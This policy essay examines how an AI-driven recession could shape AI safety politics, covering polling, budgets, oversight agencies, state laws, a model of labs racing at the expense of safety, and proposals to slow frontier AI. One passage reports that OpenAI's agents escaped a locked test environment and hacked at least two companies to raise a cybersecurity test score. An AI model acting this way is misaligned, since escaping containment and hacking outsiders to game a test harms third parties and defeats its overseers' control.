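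Neither party has most people's trust on AI. Voters in the Quinnipiac poll trusted Democrats over Republicans on the issue by 42 to 29 percent, but the parties were nearly tied in the AP-NORC poll, at 23 and 21 percent. Much of the difference probably comes from the answer options. AP-NORC let respondents say they trusted neither party, and 39 percent did. Quinnipiac respondents had to volunteer that there was no difference, and only 13 percent did. Even in the Quinnipiac poll, 29 percent of voters picked neither party on AI, more than on any of the other six issues.

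That makes the election a poor test of how AI job losses affect votes. Five weeks beforehand, voters preferred a Democratic House by 12 points, close to the party's 13-point lead on AI, and Democrats also led on health care and the cost of living. A Democratic gain would be expected even if AI had influenced nobody's vote. Races where both candidates opposed AI expansion are even weaker tests. A better test would compare similar districts with and without a candidate who campaigned on AI and jobs, and check whether that candidate beat the party's usual vote in places with many exposed office workers.

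### Whether job fears strengthen or displace concern about safety

The polls give some reason to expect a broad coalition. In an AP-NORC poll, keeping AI under human control and protecting American workers were each rated a high priority for the government by about eight in ten adults. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. The same person can also worry about both control and jobs. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an interview with a Minnesota truck driver whose main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, but who also brought up the killer robots in *Terminator*.

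Trends over time also suggest that job fears are not pushing out fears of catastrophe. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals worried that AI could end humanity rose from 42 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. If job fears were having that effect, concern about extinction should have fallen as they grew. But the trend can't rule out that job fears slowed the growth in concern about extinction.

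Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the reverse effect in their 2025 paper *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three experiments, 10,800 participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. But participants were already much more concerned about immediate harms, so heavy news coverage of those harms might still reduce concern about catastrophe.

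Studies of public opinion on climate change offer a closer parallel to what might happen in a slump. Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen found that when unemployment rose in a US state, residents searched Google less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment". In California counties where unemployment rose, fewer residents named the environment as the most important issue. But Matto Mildenberger and Anthony Leiserowitz, who followed the same Americans from 2008 to 2011, found little sign that economic hardship had weakened belief in climate change. They thought what politicians were saying mattered more. So a recession may shift people's attention without changing their beliefs.

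AI also differs from climate change because people would suspect AI of causing the job losses. Layoffs would keep AI in the news, whereas the 2008 recession gave people no reason to think about carbon emissions. The risk to safety policy is that this attention goes to other AI issues, as may already be happening with data centers. In the Annenberg survey, opposition to local data centers rose 12 points to 61 percent between early spring and summer 2026, while the share who wanted more AI regulation rose only 2.5 points, which could be due to chance.

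Voters seem able to worry about layoffs and catastrophe at once, so concern about layoffs is more likely to crowd out concern about catastrophe among legislators, who have limited time and can choose which worry to address. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards over no regulation by 78 to 8 percent, and over a ban on more powerful systems by 66 to 21 percent. The institute, which works on AI policy, chose the alternatives. In a slump, a safety law would compete with higher unemployment benefits, lower electricity bills and limits on layoffs, which a member of Congress could also present to voters as action on AI.

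## Public budgets, agencies and laws in a downturn

In a slump, governments collect less tax and pay more in benefits, which leaves legislators less money for other spending. The agencies that oversee AI mostly depend on funding that legislators approve every year.

The US government gets most of its revenue from people's incomes. Between October 2025 and July 2026, individual income taxes and social insurance taxes (mostly payroll taxes) raised $3.89 trillion of its $4.49 trillion in revenue, or 87 percent, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026). The corporate income tax raised less than 7 percent. Individuals also pay income tax on dividends, capital gains and business profits, so taxes on wages make up somewhat less than 87 percent of revenue.

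### What a smaller labor share would do to revenue

Suppose wages are 60 of every 100 dollars of national income and the government taxes them at 20 percent. The other 40 dollars go to owners of capital, who pay 10 percent. Revenue is then 12 + 4, or 16 dollars. In an economy of $32 trillion, that is $5.1 trillion a year, close to what the income, payroll and corporate taxes raise. The two rates are rough averages that fit this total.

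If the labor share falls to 45 percent, as in Anthropic's extreme scenario, revenue drops to 9 + 5.5, or 14.5 dollars.

| | Output | Labor share | Revenue | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 60% | 16.0 | |
| Same output | 100 | 45% | 14.5 | −9% |
| Output falls by a tenth | 90 | 45% | 13.1 | −18% |
| Output grows as in Anthropic's extreme scenario | 132 | 45% | 19.1 | +20% |

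The government loses $480 billion a year if output stays the same, but nothing if output grows by more than about 10 percent. Whether AI hurts the budget therefore depends mostly on demand for what AI produces.

A loss of $480 billion would increase the federal deficit by about a quarter. The deficit reached $1.99 trillion in fiscal 2026, the largest in five years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). Raising the tax rate on capital income from 10 to 12.7 percent would replace the money, but the tax could be hard to collect because companies can move profits abroad and shareholders can put off capital gains tax by not selling. Companies can also deduct the cost of new equipment, so an AI building boom shrinks their tax bills while it lasts. Corporate tax receipts fell in the first eight months of fiscal 2026 even though total receipts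 rose 5 percent, according to the CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2026).

Employers withhold tax from every paycheck, but the government needs auditors to collect tax on profits. The White House's fiscal 2027 budget proposal would move money away from tax enforcement, according to Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump's FY27 budget* (2026).

The total also does not show the loss to Social Security, which is funded mainly by payroll tax. Corporate profits are not subject to that tax, so if wages fell by a quarter, payroll tax revenue would fall by roughly a quarter, with nothing to offset it. Social Security, Medicare and interest on the debt made up 52 percent of federal spending from October to July. Congress does not vote on that spending each year, so spending cuts tend to fall on the agencies whose budgets it does vote on.

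### Why states have less room than Washington

The federal government can borrow through a slump, but every state except Vermont has some kind of balanced-budget rule. Most of these rules allow borrowing for roads and buildings, but they generally stop a state from borrowing year after year to pay its staff. If a state plans to spend $100 billion and collects $94 billion, it has to cover the $6 billion gap with reserves, higher taxes or spending cuts. After 2008, state and local governments cut roughly 700,000 jobs.

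State budgets matter for AI governance because the main American laws on dangerous models are state laws. California's budget is especially exposed to a fall in share prices. The state gets well over half of its general fund from personal income tax, and the top 1 percent of earners pay around 40 percent of that tax, much of it on stock options and capital gains. If AI displaced office workers while share prices rose, California's revenue might barely fall, but if the AI boom collapsed, the state would have to cut spending quickly.

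### What AI oversight costs

The US government's testing center for AI is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its $10 million annual budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and equals about one minute of federal revenue.

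| | Money | Staff | Powers over AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | $10 million a year, plus a temporary loan | $10 million would pay about 40 people at $250,000 each, with nothing left for computing | Tests models that companies share voluntarily |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | About $80 million a year | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | Tests models that companies share voluntarily |
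| AI Office (EU) | €46.5 million to set it up | More than 125 in 2025 | Can demand information; the European Commission can fine companies |

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the American center has about $15 million in funding for fiscal 2026, including the loan, and that even a minimal version of the center would need $26 million a year. The federal government spends over $6 trillion a year, so it could afford $26 million in any plausible recession.

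The center's recent troubles did not come from a recession either. ABC News reports that in April 2026 the center's new director lost the job within days, and that the next one resigned after a few months. The center has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political interference, while others think this could bring the center more attention and money.

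Not everyone in power wants the center to stay small. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in January that the center could "benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported. In June, a House committee advanced a bill to establish the center in law and authorize funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even if the bill becomes law, Congress would still have to vote separately to provide the money.

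Cuts to cybersecurity also reflect both politics and money. The 2027 budget proposal would cut $707 million from the agency that protects critical infrastructure from hackers, which already has nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025, according to MeriTalk. Congress may reject the cut. It largely preserved core research funding for 2026 despite proposed cuts, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*.

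A slump could still hurt small agencies, because some cuts apply to agencies of every size. A 5 percent cut would cost CAISSI $500,000, enough to employ two people. A hiring freeze would do more damage to an office that has not yet hired its experts.

### Regulation after 2008

The financial crisis led to both stronger and weaker regulation within five years. In July 2010, with unemployment above 9 percent, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and a council to watch for risks to the whole financial system. The act also required existing agencies to write hundreds of rules. The European Union set up three new financial supervisors in 2011, during its own debt crisis.

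In 2011, to force a deal on the deficit, Congress scheduled automatic spending cuts, known as sequestration, that would take effect unless it reached one. It didn't, and in March 2013 most domestic agencies lost about 5 percent of their annual funding.

Falling revenue does not explain why Congress created the new bureau when it did and cut the agencies later. Federal revenue dropped from $2.57 trillion in 2007 to $2.10 trillion in 2009 and had barely recovered when Congress created the bureau. By 2013, when Congress cut the agencies, revenue was $2.77 trillion, above its level before the crisis, and the deficit was half what it had been in 2009. The government could also borrow for ten years at about 2 percent interest.

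Elections explain the timing better. Democrats held the presidency and both houses of Congress in 2010, and Republicans who had campaigned on cutting spending won the House that November. Reformers also had a plan ready, because Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed a consumer finance agency in 2007.

Dodd-Frank gave new duties to both the consumer bureau and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, but how each fared afterward depended heavily on who funded it. The bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, so Congress does not vote on its budget each year, and it had more than 1,000 employees by 2013. The commission depends on annual votes. Its budget fell from $202 million in 2011 to about $195 million in 2013, when the administration had asked for $308 million, even though Dodd-Frank had given it a huge new market to police, in the financial contracts called swaps.

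Separate funding did not protect the bureau forever. In 2025 Congress nearly halved the cap on its funding, and the Trump administration tried to lay off most of its staff.

A fee on AI companies could fund a regulator in a similar way. It would work well if AI displaced workers while AI companies prospered, because the money would come from the growing part of the economy. If the slump began with a collapse in AI investment, revenue from the fee would fall just as companies came under pressure to cut corners.

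Reckless lending had caused the slump that led to the 2010 law, so restricting it addressed both the danger and the reason voters were angry. In an AI slump, by contrast, people would lose their jobs because AI worked as intended, and a safety law that required testing models for help with bioweapons would not bring those jobs back. Voters' anger could still help such a law through Congress, but only if someone linked the law to the job losses.

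### Which laws cover dangerous models and which cover jobs

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to a November summary by The Paypers. The act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will be the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in July.

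None of the three treats job losses as a danger. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The loss of a million accountants' jobs to an AI model would not meet that definition.

The EU has stronger powers. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission had gained the power that month to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue. For a company with $50 billion of revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York.

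The EU has postponed its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, which include software that screens job applicants or evaluates employees. An amendment that took effect in July moved the rules to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Supporters of the delay argued that technical standards were not ready and that European companies needed relief. The EU agreed to this delay without a slump caused by AI, and such a slump would give the same companies a stronger argument for another delay.

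| Law | Main duties | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Dangerous models |
| RAISE Act (New York, 2027) | Safety plans, faster incident reports | Dangerous models |
| SB 315 (Illinois, 2027) | Independent audits from 2028 | Dangerous models |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Documentation; safety tests for the most capable | Dangerous models, copyright |
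| EU high-risk rules (delayed) | Checks and human oversight | Unfair or unsafe decisions about people |
| SB 951 (California, July 2027) | Notice when AI causes a mass layoff | Job losses |
| Public Act 26-15 (Connecticut) | Disclosure in layoff notices and hiring | Job losses, automated decisions |

California also passed SB 947, which bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to fire or discipline someone, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). This protects workers from bad decisions by software, but a manager can still decide to replace them with it.

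Congress has passed very little AI legislation. In August, the *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list kept by the law firm Steptoe, showed only one enacted law, on intimate images shared without consent.

### Whether officials would see displacement in time

The Bureau of Labor Statistics could detect mass layoffs quickly. In its monthly survey of about 60,000 households, a change of roughly 0.2 percentage points in the unemployment rate is usually meaningful, and 1.5 million sudden layoffs could raise the rate by 0.9 points. The bureau would have much more trouble detecting jobs that companies never filled, or showing that AI was the cause.

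The Bureau of Labor Statistics once had a better tool than it has now, the Mass Layoff Statistics program, which used unemployment claims to find employers that had let many people go and asked larger ones why. The bureau ended the program in 2013 to absorb its share of sequestration, the automatic federal spending cuts. Few voters would have noticed, but when the same cuts put air traffic controllers on unpaid leave and delayed flights, Congress fixed the problem within a week.

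Shutdowns and political pressure also threaten the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The bureau has no unemployment rate for October 2025 because a government shutdown stopped the survey. In August 2025, President Trump fired the bureau's head after weak job figures.

Some states now ask employers directly about AI's role in layoffs. New York added a question about AI to its layoff notices in 2025. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that no company has yet cited AI in one. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts that US employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21 percent of the cuts it tracked. New York has about 6 percent of the country's jobs, so its proportional share would be more than 8,000. Some announced cuts are only plans, and some are too small to require a notice, but a count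 of zero is very hard to believe. Companies may impress investors by citing AI, but they gain nothing by reporting it to the state labor department.

California's new law may produce better information because employers' layoff notices must disclose AI's role when AI "wholly or substantially" causes the displacement. The state must also publish a quarterly summary. But an employer with several reasons for a layoff can argue that AI wasn't a substantial one. The law leaves penalties and size thresholds unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. Layoff notices also don't cover jobs that employers never advertised.

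New York's AI Labor Information Act would come closer. The bill, which the legislature passed in June, would require annual reports on how AI affects hiring, layoffs, hours and tasks, according to the National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026). It would cover businesses with more than 50 employees and all publicly traded ones, as Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill* explains. Governor Kathy Hochul had not acted on it by early September, and legislators were urging her to, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026). Even if she signs it, each report would cover a full calendar year, so a wave of layoffs in January would not show up until about a year later, when a downturn could be well under way.

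The federal version is the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat. It would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI layoffs to the Labor Department, which would publish the results, according to *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (Sen. Mark Warner's office, 2025). The Senate sent the bill to a committee in November 2025. Giella reports that House members from both parties introduced their own version this June. Like Wyden's benefits bill, the legislation must be reintroduced if it does not pass by early January.

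It is one of six bills on AI and jobs, most of them about data and training, that the research organization GovAI reviewed in *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*. GovAI questions whether anyone can reliably attribute a layoff to AI, and the New York notices suggest the doubt is justified. A simpler rule would require large employers to report hires, departures and open positions by occupation every month, without giving reasons. Researchers could then compare occupations that AI can do with those it can't, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did with payroll records.

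### What a slump would put at risk

Budget cuts would probably do most harm to work that no law requires and few voters see, such as CAISSI's tests and detailed labor statistics. Safety plans and incident reports are less exposed to cuts because companies pay for them. But if a state has nobody qualified to read the reports, companies soon learn that they can submit vague ones. Illinois partly avoids this problem by having private auditors do the checking, though government staff must still make sure the auditors are competent and independent.

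State laws on dangerous models are more vulnerable to pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year limit on state AI rules from a budget bill. The limit was tied to federal broadband money. States' finances were fairly healthy then, and a state would find it harder to refuse money in a deep recession. For example, many states changed their education laws to improve their chances of winning money from Race to the Top, a $4.35 billion school reform competition in the 2009 federal stimulus.

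Pre-emption could also come with better federal oversight. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from June, would authorize $100 million a year for the federal testing center from 2027 to 2029 and includes a contested pre-emption provision, according to Tech Jack Solutions. A tenfold increase in funding might be worth giving up some state rules, provided the new federal duties were as strict as the rules they replaced and Congress appropriated the money. The risk is that pre-emption would be permanent, while Congress would have to approve the money every year.

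Rushed legislation has a mixed record. In 2002, five weeks after the telecom company WorldCom admitted a huge accounting fraud, President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Its requirements for checking financial controls proved so expensive for small companies that Congress later exempted the smallest from part of them. But the act also created a fee-funded regulator for auditors that survived the 2008 crisis.

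An emergency AI law would most likely deal with layoffs, since voters would be angry about them, and Congress would have to define an AI layoff before anyone had a reliable way to identify one. The law could also weaken safety rules even if nobody intended it to. Members of Congress desperate to extend unemployment benefits might accept pre-emption of state AI laws to win enough votes, and few people would read that part of the bill before it passed.

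## Rivalry between AI companies and between states in a downturn

Legislators might also abandon AI safety rules in a slump because they fear that foreign companies would get ahead. AI companies likewise fear falling behind one another. A slump would change how many of them survive, how much money they have, and how much they lose by coming second.

### A model of teams that trade safety for speed

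*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

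A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *µ* measures how much capability matters, and when it is small, a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. But one time in *n* it would have won anyway, and then it has only made a disaster more likely, at an expected cost of *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

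*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

and teams choose full safety if this exceeds 1. More rivals make each team less careful because it is less likely to be the one whose AI goes wrong. Firms in *The AI Layoff Trap* ignore their rivals' lost sales for a similar reason.

If each team knows its own capability, weak teams take the most risks. If every team knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, and its safety is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. The formulas give these chances of disaster for some invented values:

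| | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five teams (*e* = 0.5, *µ* = 2) | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Three teams | 0% | 25% | 32% |
| Five teams, more hostile (*e* = 0.8) | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Three teams, more hostile (*e* = 0.8) | 17% | 42% | 46% |
| Five teams, more to gain from cutting corners (*µ* = 1) | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Going from five teams to three makes the race safer, but if hostility also rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the risk returns almost to its original level.

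A slump could raise *e* without making companies more hostile to each other. If a company rates a disaster at 0, a rival's success at 50 and its own at 100, *e* is 0.5. If coming second would probably mean bankruptcy, the company might rate a rival's success at only 20, which raises *e* to 0.8. A bigger prize could also raise *e*. If the company rates its own success at 200 and a rival's still at 50, *e* is 0.75.

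The effect of scarcer funding depends on who loses it. With *e* at 0.5 and all capabilities known, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8. If a funding shortage cuts its lead to 0.2, it chooses 0.4. If the slump instead ruins its closest rival, the leader can be more careful.

More teams can lower the risk. When each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot (*µ* = 5), the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five, because a weak, reckless team seldom beats four others.

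The percentages are only illustrative. The model has a single finish line, whereas real companies release new systems every few months and can lose customers after an accident. It also leaves out investors and governments, so judging how a slump would affect them requires other evidence.

### How a slump could speed up the race

Companies with falling sales may buy more AI to save on wages. The finding that routine jobs disappeared mostly around recessions gives this some support. In CitriniResearch's scenario, these purchases keep AI companies growing through the slump.

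But more sales don't necessarily pay for more powerful models. Suppose an AI company earns $70 billion from customers and raises $30 billion from investors. It spends $50 billion on serving customers and $50 billion on research and training. If the investment stops and the company still spends $50 billion on serving customers, its research and training budget drops to $20 billion. If customers trying to save money then buy another $20 billion of AI, serving them costs about $14 billion, so the research and training budget rises to only about $26 billion. Extra demand keeps the race going only if AI companies have high profit margins or need little outside money.

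Anthropic may be getting closer to that position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company has had two profitable quarters in a row and is preparing to sell shares to the public. But Karpf also argues that competing for market share and investors' money under few rules is likely to lead to the worst outcomes. A company that needs to impress investors in a weak market has more reason to release a model early.

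Microsoft set a small precedent for cutting oversight while protecting AI development. In January 2023, it announced 10,000 layoffs and, five days later, a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. The news site Platformer reported that the layoffs included Microsoft's ethics and society team, though the company kept other staff who worked on responsible AI. This was one small team at one company, and there was no recession at the time.

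In a downturn, governments may protect AI because it is one of the few industries still growing. In March 2025, during a long property slump, China announced a state-backed venture fund meant to attract about 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) over 20 years for AI and other advanced technologies. The US government has been friendly to the industry even without a slump. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." AI investment already supports growth, so a president facing high unemployment would find it hard to ask for less of it.

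Fear of China could have the same effect. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants AI development to slow down, but also writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei resolves this tension by arguing that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. As in the race model, the case for caution then depends on the leader's margin. It would weaken if American companies lost private funding while Beijing kept supporting Chinese companies. But the lead might not change if a worldwide slump also hurt China's exports and budget.

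### How a slump could slow it down

Investors can withdraw quickly. US venture capital investment fell from about $105 billion in 2000 to about $40 billion in 2001 and roughly $20 billion in 2003. The telecom companies Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002. A similar collapse would stop many AI companies from training larger models, especially companies that had borrowed to pay for data centers.

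The slowdown might not last. Telecom companies once laid far more optical fiber than anyone needed at the time, and internet companies later used it cheaply. Data center buildings and power connections could be just as useful to companies that survive an AI bust, although chips become outdated within a few years.

The AI companies that survive a downturn would not necessarily be the most careful ones, because survival might depend on when a company last raised money. Amazon, for example, sold about $670 million of bonds in February 2000, weeks before technology shares peaked. It cut 15 percent of its staff a year later but outlasted many rivals.

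Higher interest rates discourage companies from building new data centers but make it more expensive to leave existing ones idle. A company with $100 billion of debt pays about $1.2 billion in interest over 90 days at a rate of 5 percent, and twice that at 10 percent. Higher rates could therefore make companies less willing to delay a model for safety tests.

The recent training delays came while money was plentiful, and a company close to bankruptcy might not have stopped. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a training delay in November, according to Lotz's *Anthropic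 CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

Public pressure could also slow AI companies, particularly by blocking data centers, which most Americans already oppose in their own communities. However, a town with high unemployment may become more eager for the construction jobs that data centers bring.

The effect on rivalry therefore depends largely on the kind of slump. If AI displaces workers while AI companies prosper, the companies will have the money to keep racing or to wait. If AI investment collapses, they will probably train fewer large models and take more risks with the ones they have, so development would be slower but not clearly safer.

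### Which proposals to slow AI mention jobs

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on July 28. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, because companies and countries face "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and their request concerns AI that develops more AI rather than AI that replaces workers in other fields.

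The lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged AI companies, in a September statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), to coordinate on slowing development until safety research had made progress. But competition law can make it illegal for rivals to agree on such limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support.

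That September essay lists "serious economic disruption" among AI's risks, but Amodei gives two other reasons for slowing down: AI's growing role in building its successors, and the OpenAI breach. The November essay proposes a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, external evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of development. None of the five is specifically about employment. *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* (The Decoder) reported that Anthropic kept its proposals on job losses in the separate June framework.

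The speed limit would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself. The difference suggests how much longer a company will wait if its rivals must wait too.

The evaluators are useful for the same reason, since no company can trust a shared limit that it can't check. In the race model, more information about capability makes the race more dangerous. Evaluators would avoid that problem if they confirmed that a company took its promised precautions without revealing how advanced its models were.

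David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December, meaning that the rules would benefit the companies they regulate. This can happen if smaller rivals can't afford to comply, so the objection would be stronger in a slump, when small companies are already short of money. In September, Sacks had said that AI companies could slow down voluntarily but should get nothing in return, and that he preferred product liability to government approval of models (Constantin 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Amodei wants both liability and regulation. Liability is a weaker deterrent in a slump, because a company that expects to go bankrupt has less to fear from a lawsuit.

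*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the November proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. They may do better in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress.

On December 7, Amodei said that employment risks might limit how fast the United States deploys AI, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026). He still opposed a pause by the American industry alone. But he said the industry should consider a worldwide pause that everyone could verify, although he thought the chance of agreement was extremely small, according to 格隆汇's Chinese-language report *Anthropic CEO：出于就业风险考虑，AI的部署可能需要放缓* (2026). His November essay had called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

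Slowing deployment is different from slowing development. A limit on replacing office workers would reduce AI companies' sales but let them go on training more dangerous models. Making companies wait 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor would do little for an accountant whom an existing model can replace. Voters angry about layoffs might support either measure, but neither would protect them from both job loss and dangerous models.

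### Chips, China and the Manchester Compact

US chip controls are meant to preserve the American lead in AI. Since November 19, companies have needed a license to use advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Chinese AI company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to such data centers entirely, The Business Times reported. Amodei supports three bills on chip controls, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has opposed him on China all year.

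A slump would strengthen the argument for selling chips to China. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 percent of the revenue. A government with a larger deficit and a struggling chip industry might make more such deals. These would help Chinese companies catch up, and in the race model a smaller lead makes the leader less careful. However, the deals might also reduce hostility.

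China's economic planning agency said in November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of AI systems, the Chinese news site ifeng reported. The government had already addressed jobs in its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, which aims to spread AI through most of the economy by 2030 but also calls for assessments of the risk to employment and more support for innovations that create jobs. In a case that Beijing's labor authorities publicized in December 2025, arbitrators ruled that replacing an employee's work with AI was not by itself a legal reason to dismiss him. China may therefore try to slow layoffs without slowing AI development.

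Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on AI during the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Employment is not a separate topic, though it could fit under beneficial use.

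| Position | Main aim | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Tools to slow automated AI development | Not part of the request |
| Amodei, September | Evaluators and coordinated limits | A listed risk, but not a main reason to slow down |
| Amodei, November | A federal safety law | Not among the five principles |
| Amodei, December | Possibly slower deployment | The reason for slowing |
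| Sacks | Liability instead of government approval | Not part of the objection |
| US chip controls | Limit China's computing power | Not covered |
| China's AI Plus plan | Rapid adoption | Assess job risks, encourage job creation |
| Manchester Compact | Human control of AI | Not one of its four topics |

### How countries cooperated in two earlier slumps

In June 1930, the Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act raised already high US taxes on imports. Canada and several European countries retaliated, each trying to keep jobs at home. The dollar value of world trade fell by about two-thirds between 1929 and early 1933, although lower prices and incomes caused much of the decline. Sixty-six countries then met in London to stabilize currencies and reduce trade barriers, but the conference collapsed after President Roosevelt refused to fix the value of the dollar.

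The economists Barry Eichengreen and Douglas Irwin found that countries that stayed on the gold standard restricted trade more. The gold standard kept them from cutting interest rates or letting their currencies fall, so they had fewer ways to fight unemployment. Relief for displaced workers could similarly help AI diplomacy, because a government that can support these workers' incomes is under less pressure to blame foreigners or promote its own AI companies whatever the consequences.

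Governments cooperated more in 2008 and 2009. In November 2008, G20 leaders promised not to introduce new trade barriers for a year. World Bank researchers found that 17 of the 20 members had broken the promise within months, but the new restrictions affected only about 1 percent of world imports. In April 2009, the leaders agreed on $1.1 trillion of support, mostly for the International Monetary Fund and trade finance.

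An agreement to slow AI would be harder to keep than the promises on tariffs or the 2009 stimulus. Exporters notice a tariff immediately, and their governments can retaliate and later settle the dispute. A government might not notice a rival's secret training run in time, and if the rival gained a permanent lead, retaliation would come too late. The stimulus promises were the easiest to keep because most governments wanted to stimulate their economies anyway and gained when others did so too, whereas slowing AI means giving up something that each government wants.

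Bank regulation after the crisis is a better comparison. In September 2010, with US unemployment above 9 percent, regulators from 27 countries agreed on the main rules of Basel III, which raised the core capital that banks must hold from 2 to 7 percent of their risk-weighted assets. Banks feared losing business to foreign rivals, so a common rule was easier to accept than a national one. Supervisors could also check compliance because many already worked inside the largest banks. Amodei cites that practice as a precedent for evaluators inside AI companies.

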